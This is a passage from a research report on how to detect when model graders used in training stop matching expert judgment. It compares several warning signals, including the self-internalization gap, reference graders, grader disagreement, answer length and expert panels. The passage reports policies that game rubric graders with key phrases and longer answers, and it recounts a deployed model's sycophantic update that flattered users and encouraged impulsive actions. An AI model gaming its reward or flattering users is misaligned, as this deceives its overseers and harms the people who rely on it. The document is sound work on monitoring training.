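The conditions favored the models, because the professors were told to avoid research and spend no more than about three minutes on an answer. In EuroExec, question authors wrote what they considered an ideal answer to 33 of their own questions, and the blinded experts ranked the human answer above all six models' answers 74% of the time. Those conditions favored people, because the question authors had written the checklists themselves and had revised each question or its checklist, about 30 times on average, until a model failed at least 40% of the checklist.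 Neither result shows how models compare with professionals who have enough time and an ordinary set of questions.

A professor can recognize a better answer than the one she would write in three minutes. Her preference therefore remains useful after models can write better answers than her hurried ones, until she can no longer tell two answers apart by reading them. Salinas and colleagues looked for signs of this. If only the best professors could see the models' faults, they should have chosen their colleagues' answers more often than the other professors did, but the researchers found no such trend. With sixteen professors, only a large effect would have shown up. The test also can't reveal a fault that all sixteen overlooked, and the harm flags include only the harm they noticed.

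Some of the questions have answers that can be checked directly. In one, a customer agrees to buy an imported car for $35,000 but backs out. The dealer pays $500 to list the car and resells it for $30,000. Under the usual rule, the dealer recovers the $5,000 shortfall plus the $500, and it doesn't matter that a collector later paid $40,000 for the car. Marking the answers to such questions right or wrong would show whether the professors' preferred answers were correct.

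The study also used a model grader, Llama 4 Maverick, to rank newer models. The researchers first checked that the grader agreed with the majority of the professors as often as the best-aligned professor did. But when a model's answer competed with a professor's, a grader could agree with the majority in most cases by always choosing the model's answer. The check therefore gives little support to the grader's ranking of the newer models, which put Claude Opus 4.7 first.

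### Why experts disagree

If disagreement among experts is noise, averaging enough verdicts will remove it. The best support for treating it as noise comes from *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), which analyzed 29,511 cases in which two or more physicians decided whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. Differences in their overall strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so the splits didn't come mainly from some physicians being stricter than others.

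Physicians disagreed more over missing information than over uncertain medicine. In a subset of cases, they split 28.0% of the time when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous. They split 13.4% of the time when the medicine itself was uncertain, about the same as the 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. If rival schools of medical thought were causing the disagreement, physicians would have split more often when the medicine was uncertain.

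Most of the variation remains unexplained. The paper attributes 81.8% of the variation in verdicts to individual cases, but this figure includes real differences between answers that meet their criteria and answers that don't. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't separate momentary lapses from lasting opinions.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* that experts hold different standards and that a single score erases them. Three psychiatrists rated 360 model responses to mental-health messages on eight scales. They had practiced together for 90 minutes beforehand, but agreement was poor on every scale. It was lowest on whether the response made its limits clear (alpha of −0.20). One psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2 on that scale and said in an interview that a high grade required an explicit reminder that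 the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough to suggest professional help. When the more lenient psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one gave a 2 in 96% of cases, and the average of 3 represents neither view.

This is a real difference of opinion, but it comes down to one rule that could be written into a rubric. Someone would then have to decide which rule the product should follow, and they couldn't settle that by measurement. Jafari and colleagues also claim that a larger pool of experts wouldn't resolve the disagreement. Three psychiatrists are too few to establish that, since each clinical philosophy the study describes belongs to only one of them.

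A more troubling possibility is that experts miss errors in fluent work, so a grader that disagrees with them may be right. There is little direct evidence on this. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models and scientists assessed research papers on microbes and cancer. Three of the models found between one and three errors in statistics or presentation that the human evaluator had missed. But the human had found four errors, and no model found more than one of those. A grader can therefore be right to disagree with an expert about one error and still miss others.

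Training can make faults harder for experts to find. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes wrong answers in which unnecessary content hid the main error and made the answers harder to check. Mahmoud's medical policy gave long answers that could have posed the same problem for a physician.

But a grader that reports more faults than the experts may be too critical. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) compared a panel of models with one human reader of translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. The panel caught 97% of the errors the reader marked, but the reader considered 35% of the translations the panel flagged to be valid. Some of those flags may have been correct, since a single reader can miss errors.

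Asking the expert to look again can help distinguish these explanations. If the disagreement is noise, she will often change her verdict without any prompting. If she holds a different standard, she will keep her verdict after reading the other side's reasons. If she missed an error, she will change her verdict once someone points it out.

### Better expert verdicts

Adding experts reduces noise but takes much more expert time. Across all of the psychiatrists' scales, one person's ratings had a reliability of 0.27, and the average of three people's ratings had a reliability of 0.53. By the formula above, reaching 0.75 would take nine psychiatrists. At EuroExec's pace of five hours per question, nine experts would need a total of 45 hours for each question.

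Several verdicts per item also show whether a fall in agreement comes from harder items. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each item. In a yes-or-no version of the task, the grader's agreement with the most common label was 0.93 when all five people agreed, 0.80 when three or four did and 0.76 when only two did. If overall agreement falls but agreement on unanimous items holds steady, the items have probably become harder. A fall on the unanimous items suggests a problem with the grader, unless all the experts have missed the same fault.

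More time should help experts find faults, but none of these studies gave experts the same work with different amounts of time. Reference material helps when it settles the question, as the documented vulnerabilities did for the security students. The law students had the court's full reasoning and still disagreed, because the court's judgment doesn't determine whether an analysis deserves a 4 or a 5. A developer who sees agreement fall can give the experts more time and context and have them judge a sample again. If their agreement with the grader recovers, the original verdicts were hurried or poorly informed. If the experts agree with each other but not with the grader, the grader is the more likely cause of the drop.

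Written criteria help most when experts have them before they start. In EuroExec, two experts' scores for the same answer correlated at 0.52 on the checklist and 0.29 on the general rubric. Explanations that experts write afterward are less dependable. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had nine experts describe how they had scored business proposals, then used the descriptions to make a model imitate each expert. For seven of the nine, the model matched the expert's scores less often when given their stated criteria and background details than when given the background details alone. The experts may have rationalized their scores, but the model, Llama 3.1 8B, was also small and may have used the descriptions badly. A reason written alongside the verdict is still useful. If a lawyer marks a memo down for omitting the warning about unpaid rent and the grader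 does not, anyone can check the memo to see which of them made the mistake.

#### Reviewing disputed items

Adjudication means having further experts review the items on which a grader and the original experts disagree. Disagreement between models can also help find difficult items. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), agreement between experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts where the models disagreed. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) found that predictions varied much more between models from different companies than between models from the same one. A panel of models from different companies therefore finds more of these items, but it won't find errors that all the models share.

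Reviewing only the disputed items makes the grader look better than it is. Suppose a grader and the experts agree on 80 of 100 memos, and adjudicators settle the other 20 by tossing a coin. About ten tosses will favor the grader, so its agreement with the revised standard will rise from 80% to about 90%, even though the tosses carry no information about the memos. Including some undisputed memos, without telling the adjudicators which ones they are, shows how often they would overturn those too.

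Adjudicators also need to be independent of the grader. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two computer scientists without experience in the datasets' subjects reviewed disputed labels while looking at two models' reasons. A fluent but wrong explanation could have persuaded them. It would be safer to have specialists judge the work first and then read both sides' reasons without knowing which came from a model.

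Even experts may not be able to settle which label is correct. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), three experts reviewed 101 items on which a model's label differed from the original human label. They split almost evenly between the two, and one expert rejected both labels in 45% of cases. A fall in agreement concentrated in items like these is not evidence against the grader, and a developer should count such items as undecided.

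#### Checking against outcomes

Experts' judgments can themselves be checked against outcomes. Raina and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.4 predicted the court's ruling correctly more often when the students had rated its analysis as comprehensive. The correlation was 0.08, and the average ratings were nearly the same for correct predictions (4.27) and incorrect ones (4.20). This is weak evidence against the students' judgment, because with 60 analyses the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.3. A correct prediction was also little evidence of legal skill, since the model was right only 77% to 82% of the time and always predicting a violation would have been right 77% of the time.

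The outcome that matters is often expensive to measure. For the contracts answers it would be how much students learn, and Salinas and colleagues recommend measuring it with randomized trials in real courses. A good outcome can also hide bad work. A memo that omits the warning does the café owner no harm if she happens to have paid her rent.

Developers learn outcomes too late to use them in judging the current model's work, but they can use the outcomes of older work to find out which experts' verdicts predicted later problems. If a grader's agreement with those experts fell, that would be much stronger evidence against the grader than a fall in its agreement with experts whose judgment nobody has tested.

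## Which signals warn earliest, and what do they cost?

Within a training run, the quickest warnings come from a stronger reference grader and from a measure based on the policy's own probabilities. Both change direction at about the time quality stops improving, so they help a developer decide which saved version of the model to keep. Between generations of models, signals that are easy to collect, such as disagreement among graders, can help developers decide where to look, but the studies that measured them don't show that they move before expert agreement falls. Fresh verdicts from blinded experts directly measure whether graders still track expert judgment, but they take hundreds or thousands of hours.

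Lead time is how long a developer has to act between a warning and the harm. Time spent collecting data shortens it. If an expert panel needs three weeks, its results will come too late to change a two-day training run, though they may still arrive well before a release.

### Within a training run

During training, the grader sees the rubric but the policy doesn't. If someone shows the policy the rubric, it can write good answers from the start, and training ought to make it write such answers unaided. Mahmoud and colleagues measure how close it has come with what they call the self-internalization gap. Each check has three steps:

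1. The researchers add each request's rubric to the policy's instructions and have the policy write ten answers. With 300 requests, this gives 3,000 rubric-guided answers.
2. They compute how probable the policy finds each answer, once with the rubric in view and once with only the request. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word), and averaging the logarithms over the tokens stops long answers from counting more.
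3. They subtract the second figure's counterpart with the rubric from the figure without it, and average over all the answers.

gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric)

The gap is normally negative, because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric in view and assigns them lower probability without it. A value closer to zero means the policy now writes from the request alone much as it would with the rubric. The table gives invented values for a policy that learns to write lease memos.

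| Training step | With the rubric | Without the rubric | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.9 | −1.5 | −0.6 |
| 200 | −0.9 | −1.1 | −0.2 |
| 400 | −0.9 | −1.3 | −0.4 |

By step 200, the policy has learned to warn about unpaid rent without a reminder. After that, it learns that the phrase "unpaid rent" is enough to earn the credit, so memos with a proper warning become less likely again. The training grader's score rises throughout, but the gap peaks at step 200.

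#### How well the gap matched the panel

In the four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the gap and the reference panel's score had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that climb for most of a run will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run. The training grader's score peaked at the last checkpoint or one check before it, so someone watching only that score would have had no reason to stop earlier.

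The gap would also close if the rubric-guided answers got worse and came to resemble the policy's ordinary ones. The researchers ruled this out for the two runs with the weak grader, where the panel's score for the rubric-guided answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. Before training, the policy scored 0.75 and 0.65 when it could see the rubric, which was better than the policies trained in those runs ever did without it.

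The gap mostly peaked at the same time as the panel's score, so it is a coincident signal rather than a leading one. In the medical runs with the weak grader, both peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter policy and at step 200 for the 14-billion one. For the 32-billion policy, the gap peaked at step 325 and the panel's score was highest at step 400, the last checkpoint. Because the panel's score had not yet fallen, the gap's earlier peak may have been a false alarm rather than a 75-step lead.

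A developer also cannot recognize a peak until later values are lower. The main runs took about a day and a half for 475 steps, or about four and a half minutes per step. A developer who checks every 25 steps and waits for three lower values would recognize the peak about six hours after it occurred. The delay wastes some computing time, but the better version of the model is still on disk.

The choice of stopping signal made little difference in these runs. Stopping where the gap peaked would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score across the three policy sizes, and stopping where the training grader's score peaked would have lost 0.45% to 1.81%. The gap would be more useful in a run like the science experiment by Yang and colleagues, where the reference score fell about 22 points, but nobody measured the gap there.

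The gap also doesn't measure anything the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end, even though the rubric-free graders mostly preferred the untrained model's answers. All the policies were Qwen2.5 models, each configuration was run once, and the standard was a panel of models. HealthBench scores peaked within 50 to 100 steps of the panel's score, but a model graded those too. It is still unknown whether the gap tracks physicians' verdicts.

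#### Other ways to catch it during training

The obvious alternative is to have a stronger grader mark a sample of outputs at intervals, as Yang and colleagues did every 20 steps. Their reference grader cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. If it reads 2,000 tokens and writes 1,000 for each answer, marking 1,000 answers costs $21, and 30 checks over a 600-step run cost about $630. That is cheap enough for most developers, so saving money isn't a strong reason to prefer the self-internalization gap. A better reason is that the gap relies on no grader's verdict and could err in different ways from the reference grader. But Mahmoud and colleagues used the panel as their standard, so they couldn't test the gap on a policy that had misled the panel. (The exploitation rate shows which criteria the policy is exploiting, but it needs the panel as well.)

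A developer can also have a language model read the training logs. Wang and colleagues planted biases in their graders, so they knew roughly when each policy began to exploit them. They gave an agent the requests, answers, scores and rubrics without telling it about the bias. The best version of the agent placed the start of the exploitation within 20 steps on average across six runs. Two simpler monitors that examined each step by itself gave no alert in three of the six runs.

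The agent finds the onset by comparing early outputs with late ones, so it dates the problem after it has begun. This delay matters because in nearly all the runs the exploit became at least 40% more common within 100 steps of its onset. The comparison also can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm, because the policy had learned to exploit the grader in all six runs.

The earliest possible warning would come before training starts. *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict when at least half of a policy's sampled outputs will exploit the reward, using the planned training recipe and data from earlier runs with other recipes. It argues that testing the starting model isn't enough, because a model that rarely exploits the reward at first may learn how during training and then do it much more often. The method covers only exploits that a detector can recognize, so it would miss a legal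 error that every available grader accepts.

### Cheap signals between generations

A new generation of models arrives every few months, which leaves time for slower measurements. Tasks, graders and scales can also change with each generation, making new results hard to compare with earlier ones, as the grader changes in GDPval-AA did. Three measurements require few enough resources to repeat for every new model.

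#### Disagreement between graders

If outputs have become too difficult to judge, graders from different companies might start to disagree. Each verdict costs about two cents at the prices above. But graders share errors, and a mistake they all make causes no disagreement.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much this matters. Among ten graders, the average correlation between the errors of any two was 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent graders:

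equivalent number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With n = 10 graders and r = 0.21, the result is 10/2.89, or 3.5, which matches the paper's figure. Adding more graders of the same kind barely helps, because the result can never exceed 1/0.21, or 4.8. The paper also found that accurate frontier graders shared more of their errors, even when they came from different providers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reached a similar result and concluded that shared errors make disagreement between models an unreliable signal.

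Low disagreement among graders is therefore only weak evidence that they are right, and high disagreement doesn't reliably show which grades are wrong. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error. They attributed this partly to the graders being too similar, since all of them came from one underlying model, so a panel from several companies might do better.

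A sudden rise in disagreement is still worth investigating, though harder tasks can also cause it. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each grader's accuracy and find mistakes the graders share. For professional work, experts would have to supply those examples, so interpreting even this signal takes some expert time.

#### Rubric-free verdicts and answer length

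Grading the same outputs with and without the rubric can reveal faults that the rubric doesn't cover. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the two methods mostly picked opposite winners, as clear a warning as any in these studies. But that comparison was between the final policy and the untrained one, so it doesn't show when the methods began to disagree. A developer could repeat it on earlier versions at little cost.

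Answer length takes almost no effort to track. With the weak grader, the average answer grew to 4.1 times its original length in medicine and 2.4 times in science. With the strong grader, the figures were 2.8 and 1.6. An alarm set at double the original length would have gone off in both medical runs, but only in the science run with the weak grader.

The alarm for the strong medical run would have been false if judged by the panel's rubric scores, which were still rising, but correct if judged by the rubric-free verdicts, which showed that the answers had become worse. Length is also useless as a signal when developers cap it, as with the 750-word research plans, and it can't reveal an exploit that adds no words.

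None of these studies tracked both an easy-to-collect signal and blinded experts' verdicts across the same series of models, so they can't show which changes first. The closest evidence is the timing of the self-internalization gap, but that comparison used a panel of models within single runs. For now, the best use of the easy-to-collect signals is to choose which outputs experts should examine.

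### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Informal expert testing can also be cheap, and in one case it raised a concern that the measurements had missed. In April 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline evaluations generally looked good and that the small share of users given the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, however, said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off.

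The testers were mainly worried about tone and style, and they didn't explicitly report sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy. It had to choose between the testers' impressions and the good test results, and launched the update because of the response from users.

The rollout started on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was validating users' doubts, fueling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a few days of exposure affected many people.

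This case is better evidence about expert spot checks than about model graders. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It is unclear from the account whether that signal came from a model grader. The testers were also experienced model designers, not people qualified in law or medicine, and nothing suggests they worked blind.

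The testers raised their concern before launch, when OpenAI could still have held the update back. But the case is famous because the update failed, and OpenAI doesn't report how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The company has since committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. It would be sensible to run a blinded comparison of the old and new versions whenever testers raise such a concern. About 65 comparisons can distinguish a two-thirds preference from an even split, and reading two chat answers usually takes minutes.

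### How many expert verdicts a warning needs

Detecting a fall in a grader's agreement with experts takes far more work, because the changes that matter are small compared with the noise. Suppose a developer measures agreement in two waves, one for each generation of models. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of judgments needed in each wave:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

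Here p₁ and p₂ are the agreement rates in the two waves. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall (80% power). GDPval's grader agreed with experts on about 66% of comparisons. Detecting a fall to 61% takes 7.84 × (0.2244 + 0.2379) / 0.0025, or about 1,450 judgments per wave. Detecting a fall to 56% takes about 370.

Patwardhan and colleagues report that a comparison took over an hour on average, so these figures are also the minimum expert-hours needed. Fifty experts working ten hours a week would need about three weeks to supply 1,450 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that wave would cost $145,000, more than 200 times as much as the reference grader's checks for a whole training run.

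#### What could change the numbers

The formula treats every judgment as either agreement or disagreement. Giving half credit for ties makes the scores less variable, so about 1,140 judgments would be enough if a fifth of the comparisons earned half credit. A developer whose earlier agreement rate comes from a very large sample needs only about half as many new judgments as the formula gives.

The formula also assumes that the judgments are independent, but this assumption makes its estimate too low. GDPval has nine comparisons for each combination of task and model, and a task that is hard to judge affects all nine. If verdicts on the same task have a correlation of 0.2, an invented but plausible value, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of 1 + 8 × 0.2 = 2.6, to about 3,770. Using the same tasks in both waves would offset part of this increase, because their difficulty would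 then affect both rates.

Even when the test detects a fall in the grader's agreement with experts, the grader may not have become worse. If experts still agree with each other 71% of the time, a fall from 66% to 61% means the grader's relative skill has dropped from 0.76 to 0.52. But if agreement between experts has fallen to 64.5%, the grader's relative skill is still 0.76. Distinguishing these two cases requires a second expert to judge each comparison, which doubles the expert time to at least 2,900 hours per wave. Estimating the change in relative skill precisely would take even more comparisons.

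Comparing old and new work directly makes better use of experts' time. The expert review of research plans took at most 225 hours and measured the experts' preference to within about five points. That is less time than it takes to detect a ten-point fall in agreement, and the result is more practical because it shows whether people in the field think the new model's work is better. A developer with a limited budget should start with this comparison and use the larger panel only when experts and the grader disagree about the improvement.

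The table compares the signals. Its expert-hours assume an hour per comparison unless it says otherwise.

| Signal | Measurement | How early it could move | Cost | Likely false alarm | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-internalization gap | How probable the policy finds rubric-guided answers without the rubric | Around the peak in the reference score, visible a few hours later | 3,000 extra answers per check | A dip while quality is still rising | Faults outside the rubric |
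| Stronger reference grader | Its score beside the training grader's | At its own peak, visible after a few more checks | Tens of dollars per check | The reference grader dislikes a harmless change of style | Errors that both graders share |
| Disagreement between grader families | How often their verdicts differ | Unknown | About two cents per verdict | Harder tasks or a new grader | Errors that all the graders share |
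| Rubric against rubric-free verdicts | How often the two methods pick different winners | Unknown | A second round of grading | Instructions that penalize useful detail | Faults that models overlook |
| Answer length | Average length of outputs | During training, but timing against expert verdicts is unknown | Almost nothing | Longer answers that are better | Exploits that add no words |
| Arena rank against expert grades | Change in the difference between the two | Once a new model has enough votes and grades | About 2,000 expert-hours per model in GDPval | Different tasks in the two rankings | Errors unrelated to popular taste |
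| Expert spot checks | Testers' impressions of a new model | Before release | A few hours per tester | Dislike of an unfamiliar tone | Faults that take long study to find |
| Expert review of gains | Whether experts prefer the new work to the old | Before release, or on saved versions during a long run | About 65 to 225 hours | Inconsistent experts make a real gain look small | Faults that experts overlook |
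| Blinded expert panel | Agreement with the grader and between experts | Only once agreement has fallen | 370 to 1,450 hours per wave, or double with a second expert | Outputs that are closer in quality | Small declines and faults that experts overlook |
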